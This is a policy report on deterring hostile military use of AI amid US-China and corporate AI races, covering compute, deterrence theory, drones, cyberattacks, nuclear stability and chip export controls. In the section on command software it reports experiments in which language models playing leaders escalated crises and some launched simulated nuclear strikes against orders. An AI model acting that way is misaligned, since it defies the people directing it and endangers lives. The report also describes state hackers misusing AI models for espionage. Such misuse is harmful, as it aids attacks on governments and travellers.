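# Can hostile military use of AI be deterred while safety-focused developers keep competing?

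## The question, the actors and the race

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build AI models that can write software, find security holes in computer networks and summarise intelligence reports. Armed forces want those abilities, and governments worry about what an adversary would do with them. Some of the companies say they compete to build the most advanced models because someone less careful, or openly hostile, would otherwise build them first. Critics answer that the competition takes effort away from safety work and speeds up the development of systems that adversaries will later steal, copy or download.

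Deterrence and competition are compatible only if two conditions hold at once. Hostile actors, meaning states or groups whose military use of AI someone else wants to prevent, must refrain from certain military uses. Safety-focused developers must also be able to keep competing without making AI more dangerous than it would be if they slowed down or stayed out.

Either condition is fairly easy to meet alone. A government that cared only about the first could devote all its effort to keeping its own AI ahead, and a developer that cared only about the second could stop building. But the same act often helps meet one condition and makes the other harder to meet. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Its government can use the model to patch military networks, which makes an adversary's attack less likely to work. But if a spy copies the model, the company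 has equipped the attacker too. Judging the second condition also requires a comparison with what would happen if the careful developers held back. Nobody can observe that, and much of the disagreement is about it.

### Frontier models and what they take to build

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model handles many kinds of task, from translation to programming, whereas older AI programs usually did one thing. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so the model learns its abilities rather than having them written by hand. For practical purposes the finished file of weights is the model, so anyone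 with a copy and enough chips can run it.

Training an AI model takes data, skilled people and compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A second stage refines the model for particular jobs, using less compute and a lot of human labour. By the end of 2025, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

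Those costs are rising quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Following the leading AI developers costs much less than leading. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* cites a case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned a model this way for about $10,000, not counting the model's original training. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since it needs a teacher, but it shortens the lead, which is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability.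 Followers don't need to distill an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

Compute also matters because a copied model still needs chips to run on. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by stealing frontier models. He expects their main limit to be the computing power available to adapt and run the stolen models.

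### Why one model serves civilian and military ends

Frontier models learn general skills. A model that can find the mistake in a program will do so for a bank's engineers, a navy protecting its own ships, and an intelligence service trying to break into someone else's network. The US government has explored using Anthropic's Mythos model for both defense and attack. Senior National Security Agency officials argued that patching holes in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it, as ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Meanwhile, testers were gauging whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

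Militaries also build commercial language models into systems for intelligence analysis, command and targeting, according to Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast this with nuclear technology, which occupies a narrow niche and has facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI often function identically, and an inspector could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

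But many military uses of AI don't need a frontier model. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies, cites Israel's use of AI to locate targets in Gaza and reports that Ukraine and Russia use it to guide swarms of drones. Cheap, disposable drones have changed the war in Ukraine, and a state can field them even if its large models are far behind. Preventing an adversary from reaching the frontier would do little to stop such uses.

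### The two races

In this report, a race is a competition in which each party gains from being first and so is tempted to take more risk, and two such races are under way.

Companies race for customers, investors and researchers. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but warned that the lead might not last because Google was about to raise $80 billion for its own build-out. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) estimated that the largest cloud companies, which rent computing power to many developers, were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic had told investors, in the papers for its stock market listing, that it would lose to its rivals unless it built AI that improves AI. He also concluded that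 Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unless the whole industry does.

The United States and China are racing for military and economic power. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, notes that the order mentions "the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture but contains no argument that there is one. Chinese developers also compete on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Bego distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks China is better placed in the last two.

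Each race tends to intensify the other. A government that treats frontier models as a source of national strength offers developers contracts and support. The developers present themselves as working for national goals, a trend that Bego calls "patriotic tech". A rival government then has good reason to treat every commercial release as a military advance, and it backs its own companies harder. Officials in Washington or company executives can then cite those companies' progress as a reason not to slow down. Bego suggests that strategic rivalry could also keep AI spending high after investors have lost patience, because governments would feel pressure to support the market.

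Specialists disagree about whether speed is bad in itself. Sarah Kreps, in the essay that opens the 2025 collection, argues that the dangerous period is the one before very powerful AI arrives, when states guess wrongly about each other's abilities. A fast race would shorten that period, provided the racers were open about their progress. Brundage argues the opposite in the same volume, that speed causes companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's condition of openness matters here because military work is usually the least open part of any AI programme.

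### The developers

The table lists the nine companies that seven experts graded for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The compute figures are median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American developers. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. With a million H100s, a company could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

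| Developer | Home | Compute in use, December 2025, in H100s (Epoch AI) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 1.7 million | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 1.6 million | C |
| Anthropic | United States | 1.2 million | C+ |
| Meta | United States | 1.0 million | D+ |
| xAI (SpaceX) | United States | 0.6 million | F |
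| Z.ai | China | no estimate | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | no estimate | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | no estimate | F |
| Mistral | France | no estimate | F |

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is also one of the actors, although the panel did not grade it. Chinese firms work with far less money than the American leaders. Epoch AI estimates that six of the largest Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

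A safety-focused developer is a company that builds frontier models and gives reducing their dangers as a main reason for existing. Anthropic clearly fits this definition. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it calls itself an "AI safety and research company", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Its legal form requires it to weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, which its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI fits the definition more loosely. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Google DeepMind and Meta publish plans for managing dangerous capabilities, but each is part of a corporation with other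 reasons for existing.

The companies chose these labels themselves, but the case for careful developers competing depends on a real difference between them and whoever would take their place. On the panel's scale of 0 to 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, against 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek. So Anthropic's presence at the frontier looks much more valuable if the alternative is xAI or DeepSeek than if it is OpenAI. The scores are averages of expert opinion, and each reviewer chose their own weights, so small gaps probably mean little.

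### Who counts as hostile

Hostile actors fall into three classes, and they differ mainly in what they can build for themselves and what they stand to lose.

Rival great powers can train advanced models and have nuclear weapons. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not change mutual nuclear vulnerability, so even a state with a huge AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Russia fits this category only partly. It has a great power's arsenal but does little frontier AI development, which is concentrated in the United States and China.

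Smaller states mostly depend on foreign models, chips or cloud services, and many want to depend on them less. Bego describes growing industries for AI with both civilian and military uses in Israel, South Korea, Ukraine, Britain and the European Union, and expects more governments to pay for domestic systems even when these cost more or work less well. Few people in Washington would call any of these hostile, but states they do consider hostile could also develop domestic systems.

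Non-state groups, such as terrorists and criminal gangs, cannot train a frontier model and do not need to. Brundage worries about a model that is merely "good enough" to help design a pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack, and that becomes widely available before safeguards do. Fearon, who is calm about great-power war, considers this spread of destructive ability the main threat. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

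Which actors belong in which class depends on who is judging. US officials accuse leading Chinese AI firms of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. Chinese planners face an American military under orders to dominate in AI and an American agency whose tools include a model being tested against foreign networks. Each government sees its own programme as a response to the danger posed by the other's. If a scheme for deterring "hostile" use makes sense only from the American point of view, Beijing will see the scheme itself as the threat.

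### Safety investment

We can test the claim that racing harms safety by measuring safety investment. In this report, that term means the money, staff and compute a developer devotes to reducing its models' dangers, and the time it allows for testing and repair before release.

None of these is easy to see from outside. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 staff, or 3.4 per cent. *Safety's rounding error*, which relays the count, cautions that nobody has defined a safety job and that the figure combines about 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI. Epoch AI divides three developers' spending into research compute, other compute, staff and the rest, with no separate line for safety. Two of the companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey said that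 the longest they gave an outside evaluator before release was more than two weeks, on a scale that ran up to more than five weeks. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the share of published research that concerns safety as a stand-in, so it may miss a lot of work that companies choose not to publish.

Safety spending can be measured as a total or as a share of a company's spending. When a company's compute bill grows more than tenfold in a few years, its safety budget can rise steeply while shrinking as a share. The share is probably the better guide if dangers grow along with capability, and the total if safety research mostly consists of problems that need solving once.

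### Three routes

Denial, threats and agreements are the three routes that might keep hostile actors from the military uses of AI that matter. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly divides the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into defence, retaliation and positive inducements. Each route requires something different from the developers who keep competing.

Denial makes a military use impossible or unlikely to succeed, by withholding chips and model weights or by hardening the targets. It often depends on having better AI than the attacker, which gives developers a reason to race. Threats deter an adversary by making it expect harm, either retaliation after an attack or sabotage of its AI project before the project yields a decisive advantage. A frontier developer may then become a target as well as a supplier. Agreements require the parties to limit themselves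 and let others verify that they have, which slows developers somewhat. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing down, but neither has committed to doing so first. They endorse it only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on identical and verifiable terms.

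## How deterrence works and which military uses it can reach

To deter someone is to stop them from acting by changing what they expect to happen if they do. Most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American scholars such as Thomas Schelling and Glenn Snyder asked how the United States could prevent a nuclear attack it could not block. Snyder separated deterrence from defence. Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* that defence reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, while deterrence works on the enemy's intentions. Patching a network is defence because it keeps intruders out, but the patches also deter an intruder who hears about them and decides not to try.

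Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, and deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed. Adapting Snyder's 1959 comparison, Yamashita rates punishment as the more damaging threat but the less likely to be carried out, because a government that carries out a huge threat may suffer the same in return. Denial threatens less damage, but the attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance and can estimate the losses. Snyder did not think the two could be sharply separated. For example, a defence too weak to stop an invasion may still make conquest so damaging to the invader that it stays at home. Schelling calls this "coercive" defence in *The Art of Commitment*.

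### What a threat needs

The deterrer first has to draw a line that the other side understands. Schelling thought "do nothing" much easier to convey than "do something", but even simple warnings can fail. The United States warned the Soviet Union against putting weapons in Cuba, but the Soviets went ahead, apparently because some part of the threat was unclear or unconvincing.

Someone must then notice that the line has been crossed and work out who crossed it. Both are easy when the attack is a column of tanks. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations may stay covert, and a government cannot punish an attacker without knowing who it is.

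The response also has to be feasible, and the adversary has to believe it will happen. Few people doubt that a country will defend its own territory, but a threat to fight for another country is harder to believe. Schelling describes how governments make such threats credible by giving up their own options, for example by stationing troops where an attack would hit them or burning a bridge they might have retreated across.

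Finally, the adversary has to expect that it will be better off if it holds back. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. An enemy that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first, so a threat without an assurance can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) opens by quoting a passage in which Snyder counts even the promise of a reward as a form of deterrence.

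### The condition for success

The political scientist Alexander George put the attacker's calculation into an inequality, which Yamashita reproduces:

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

Here p is the probability of retaliation, C is the cost to the aggressor, R is the damage it expects to suffer, and B is the benefit of attacking. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the aggressor thinks the left side is larger.

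George multiplies the benefit by (1 − p) because he assumes that a response would also wipe out the gain. This assumption fits an invasion that the defenders repel, but it fits espionage poorly, since a spy agency that suffers retaliation still has the stolen documents. For acts like espionage, a simpler condition is better: the actor holds back when its expected gain is less than the probability of a response times the harm that response would do to it.

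Suppose a government is considering a cyberattack on a rival's power grid. It values the expected gain at 10 and the harm from retaliation at 40. It puts the chance that the rival notices the attack at 0.9, then traces it correctly at 0.8, and then decides to retaliate at 0.5. The probability of retaliation is the product of these, 0.36, so the expected harm is 0.36 × 40, or 14.4. That is more than the expected gain of 10, so the government holds back.

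If the chance of correct tracing falls to 0.5, the probability of a response drops to 0.225 and the attacker's expected loss drops to 9. That is less than the expected gain of 10, so the attack goes ahead. The rival could threaten twice the damage, but if the bigger threat is half as believable, the expected loss is still 9. Better defences would help more, because if they halve the attacker's chance of success, the expected gain falls to 5 and deterrence works again.

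Assurance matters because a threat deters less when the government expects it might be punished anyway. If the original numbers hold but the government sees a 0.15 chance of suffering the same retaliation even if it does nothing, attacking adds only 0.21 to the probability. The extra expected loss is then 8.4, which is no longer enough to deter the attack.

Real governments have no such numbers, and deterrence depends on the attacker's guess about them, even if it is wrong. Success is also hard to recognise. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the observation that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but there may also be no attack because nobody wanted one.

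### Five uses compared

The table rates five military uses of AI against the steps above. The ratings are judgements, and several could change with better detection or a different political situation.

| Military use | Is the line clear? | Can others notice and trace it? | Is a response feasible and believable? | Does restraint pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous strike weapons | Partly, since autonomy comes in degrees | The owner yes, the autonomy only slowly | Weakly, between armies already at war | No |
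| AI-assisted targeting and command | No | Rarely | Weakly | No |
| State cyberattacks | Only for very destructive ones | Often, but with doubt about who gave the order | Weakly, for espionage | Partly |
| Biological weapons sought by small groups | Yes | Perhaps only after the harm | Weakly, against people with little to lose | Often not |
| A bid for decisive advantage through superintelligence | No | Uncertain | Only before the bid succeeds | Only if rivals hold back too |

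### Drones and targeting software

An autonomous strike weapon picks and hits its target after launch, with no human operator making the final choice. Ukrainian investigators who examined debris from several attacks believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose a drone's final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report based on the *New York Times*. In one of these attacks, on 6 July 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians.

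Ukraine has experimented too. The drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had apparently killed soldiers in a test, and that nobody had taken the experiment further (Lrytas, *Lūžio taškas karyboje*, 2026). The test took place about two years before the interview (Шподарева, *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, 2026).

People could tell whose drone had hit Zaporizhzhia without laboratory analysis, but investigators needed the wreckage to argue that software had picked the target, and newspapers reported their claim seven weeks later. Faster detection would not solve the main problem, which is that restraint puts an army at a disadvantage. Both armies jam radio links, and a drone that loses contact with its operator is useless unless it can continue alone. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news agency article, describes AI that helps drones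 navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, although it cannot yet fully replace the operator. A side that gave up this software would lose drones to jamming that its enemy's drones could withstand.

AI-assisted targeting is even harder to detect. According to Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Ukrainian forces find targets almost in real time by running AI over satellite images and over video from drones, hacked security cameras and phones. A shell aimed with AI looks the same as one aimed by officers without it, so outsiders can't tell when an army has crossed a line against using such software. Any rule requiring human involvement in targeting would have the same weakness.

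Some command software carries risks that both sides might want to avoid. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors sell programs that assign tasks to drones and propose sequences of strikes, and that several of these contractors have partnered with frontier developers. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in a simulated crisis. All five tended to escalate, and most made violent or nuclear moves, though rarely. In a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, some launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Developers have since replaced all these models, and simulations differ from real military command, so the results are better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is now. A government could reasonably fear that its own software would escalate a crisis, which gives it a reason for restraint that does not depend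 on threats from others.

### Why ordinary battlefield use resists threats

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from "compellence", which makes them act. Getting an opponent to stop something it is already doing is mostly compellence. A deterrer can set up a threat and wait, indefinitely if the threat works. Compellence requires making the first move, setting a deadline and finding a form of pressure that can be called off when the other side complies. To comply, the opponent has to reverse course, usually in public.

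Russia and Ukraine are well past being able to wait before using AI in their drones. By Ferguson's figures, which rest largely on Ukrainian official claims, Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026 alone. Threatening to use AI in drones if the other side does cannot deter either side, because both already use it. Other threats have also lost much of their force. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, and two countries in a full-scale war have already used a great deal of theirs.

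He adds in passing that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle. He meant a car on the road, but the remark fits a drone even better. A commander loses little when a cheap drone is shot down, so the threat has to target people or things that the commander values more.

The pressure to adopt AI would continue even without jamming. Ferguson argues that no human staff could direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only AI-enabled defences could react in time to an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. He advocates Western rearmament, and some of his forecasts go well beyond the evidence, but his point about reaction time is hard to dismiss because it gives even an army that has no wish to attack anyone a reason to want the same technology. The pressure is stronger on a country fighting an invasion. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use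 of Battlefield AI?* describes the choice as one between survival, autonomy and ethics, and Ukraine will not give up a useful weapon to avoid a penalty less severe than what Russia is already doing to it.

Deterrence has a fair chance against specific, well-defined acts, even while drones with AI on board hit trucks and trenches every day. Schelling thought the problem of how much to demand disappears when an activity is discrete and well defined, such as spy flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, because the demand can simply be "not at all". Some military uses of AI are also discrete, such as loading autonomous drones with a chemical agent, sending them into a country that is not in the war, or attacking another state's nuclear command network with AI-guided weapons. Each would be a visible break with current practice, and the victim or its allies would still have serious responses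 available.

### Cyberattacks

State hacking is the best documented of the five uses, largely because AI developers can watch what their customers do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Russia-linked espionage group had used its Claude model against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The hackers broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and changed the records that direct internet traffic, sending travellers' connections to servers they controlled. Anthropic matched the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

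Anthropic noticed the operation, traced it fairly well and disrupted it, and says it shares intelligence from such cases with authorities where appropriate. The response was the weak step, because losing access to one company's model probably does little harm to an intelligence service. It can switch to another, including an open-weight model that no company monitors. Governments also don't treat espionage as clearly unacceptable, since nearly all of them practise it. As Martin notes, the report omits figures on the scale of misuse, so outsiders can't tell what share of operations Anthropic catches.

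AI may change how attacks are traced and could make tracing harder. Investigators have often treated an attack's skill and scale as signs that a state was behind it. That inference is now much weaker, according to Riley (2026) in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*. In November 2026, Google described what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which Russian-speaking hackers carried out with a system called exploit_agent. Its tools traded stealth for speed and left plenty of forensic traces, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Such tools make an attack easier to notice and study. But the hackers' language doesn't show that the Russian government ordered the attack, and a threat of retaliation against Moscow depends on establishing that link.

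Threats probably do more to prevent an attack that would black out a city than to prevent the daily theft of information. Such an attack would more clearly cross a line, the victim would put far more effort into tracing the culprit, and a threat of severe retaliation would be more credible.

### Biological weapons and small groups

The line is very clear for biological weapons, but a small group may not care about the punishment. Schelling observed that a threat of pain requires a victim with something to lose, and that the person making the threat needs to know what the victim treasures. A government has cities, an army and its own survival to protect, but a handful of people who expect to die or never be found may have nothing that a state can usefully threaten.

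The evidence on how AI affects the risk from biological and chemical weapons consists of expert assessments. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks these weapons were becoming easier for terrorists to use even before very capable AI, and that AI would speed up the trend and make laboratory accidents more likely. In the same volume, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and he expects it to dramatically lower the barriers to making biological weapons. Neither can say how many groups would try to make or use such weapons.

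The threat of punishment can still help deter a state from sheltering or supplying such a group, provided investigators can show the connection. Fearon warns about groups "ambiguously connected with states", and a sponsor would want that ambiguity. For groups with no sponsor, deterrence depends almost entirely on denial, through control of materials, safeguards on models and protection of the public. Fearon sees some hope in the fact that Washington and Beijing could both gain from keeping this ability away from terrorists, however much they distrust each other, although the civilian value of the same technology would make cooperation very difficult.

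### A bid for superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. The fear is that one state could use it to gain an advantage too large for anyone to resist. Threatening to punish that state later is a poor deterrent, because once it has succeeded, punishing it may be impossible. Rivals would have to act while the project is still under way, which is close to a preventive attack. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, they would sabotage any such project before it succeeds.

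*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes the incentives using two imaginary countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower loses by attacking and can live with the consequences of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the follower worse off than a war would, so attacking becomes tempting.

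The follower would have to choose without knowing which case it was in, because no accepted line separates a training run for a better commercial model from a bid for dominance, and the same data centre could serve both. Pruet and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI will allow major scientific discoveries inside a data centre with very little for outsiders to see. They also argue that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. A leader that wants to avoid an attack therefore has to reassure its rival as well as threaten it, and a company that advertises sudden leaps in capability makes that reassurance less convincing.

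### Would AI undermine nuclear retaliation?

How much a state would gain by winning such a bid depends partly on whether it could escape nuclear retaliation. A nuclear state is safe from a disarming attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. Submarines survive because nobody can find them, and missiles on trucks because they keep moving. If AI let an attacker find nearly all of both, the victim could no longer carry out its threat to retaliate.

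Pruet and colleagues argue for concern by supposing that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that boat's service life. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to this disturbance, and AI can help pick it out of background noise and combine it with other signals. These sensors need very low temperatures, so a material that worked at higher ones would make them easier to deploy widely. AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. The tenfold speedup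 is also a supposition, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Mobile launchers face a more familiar threat from large numbers of cheap sensors. Ferguson argues that with tens of thousands of coordinated AI-enabled drones a day, the United States could have found and destroyed many more of Iran's mobile missile launchers during the 2026 war. That may be true, but a first strike against a nuclear state has to destroy practically all of its nuclear weapons, a much higher standard than success in a conventional war. Suppose a country has 20 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one independently. The chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 82 per cent, which still leaves the attacker nearly one chance in five of losing a city or more.

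Fearon doubts that AI can remove this uncertainty. A disarming strike would happen once, against a particular enemy, with no chance to rehearse it under real conditions. A vast number of things would have to go right together, and the attacker would lack the data to predict whether they would, however capable its AI model. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues from theoretical computer science that combining all the necessary sensor data is an intractable problem even for a very good computer. The defender has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movement and command systems with no connection to outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would leave the attacker vulnerable, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country along drug trafficking routes. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet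 its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far stronger countries.

Fearon accepts that AI might weaken today's retaliatory forces, but he expects states to restore them through an arms race with dangers of its own. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, so it no longer limits a buildup. Fearon's main disagreement with Pruet and colleagues is about timing. His countermeasures work if the defender foresees the problem and has time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues worry that sensing could improve within a few years, while navies plan submarines over decades. Decoys and random movement can be arranged quickly, which supports Fearon's view on launchers. The question is more open for submarines, because a navy cannot replace its fleet in five years.

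Fear could also do damage without any breakthrough. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and Brundage warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. But if Fearon is right about the facts, reaching very powerful AI first would not bring the leap in military power that could justify panic or a preventive war. That would weaken one of the main reasons governments give for racing.

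Yamashita's conclusion is less reassuring about hostile acts short of invasion. He quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on what Jervis called the stability-instability paradox: when all-out nuclear war is firmly deterred, each side is relatively free to provoke the other at lower levels of violence. Hacking a ministry or sending autonomous drones into a proxy war is far below the threshold at which any government would plausibly launch a nuclear missile.

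## Denying hostile actors the means

Threats do little to deter a spy agency that expects no serious retaliation, or a small group with nothing to lose. Denying them the means can still work against both, because it does not depend on what they fear. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips. An actor that cannot get them can copy or imitate someone else's model, or pose as an ordinary customer. Even with a capable model, its attacks fail if the targets have fixed their weaknesses.

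### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs. Other American rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

U.S. policy on selling finished chips to China has gone back and forth. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200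 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the department's export control bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster.

Most of these chips have not reached the mainland, and the main obstacle is now the Chinese government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August China was approving H200 imports case by case and required most of each company's American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

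A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The export control bureau says a new American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

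According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

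That threshold is low for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. To assemble 50,000 H100s without crossing it, a company would have to rent from about 66 separate sites. The rule counts sites as one if a network lets them share work, and a large training run needs its chips closely connected. It is much easier to split the work of running a finished model among unconnected sites. If officials enforce the rule, it should therefore hinder training more than use, but many hostile actors only need to use a model.

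Enforcement depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, to find out how Chinese companies get round its existing policies. Researchers have fairly good estimates of the physical chips China makes and buys, but not of the computing power it rents. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, any cloud providers that track how much China rents do not publish the figure.

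Smuggling is also hard to measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the chips leak out as finished computers move through a complicated supply chain towards data centres, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China*).

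### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty range. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

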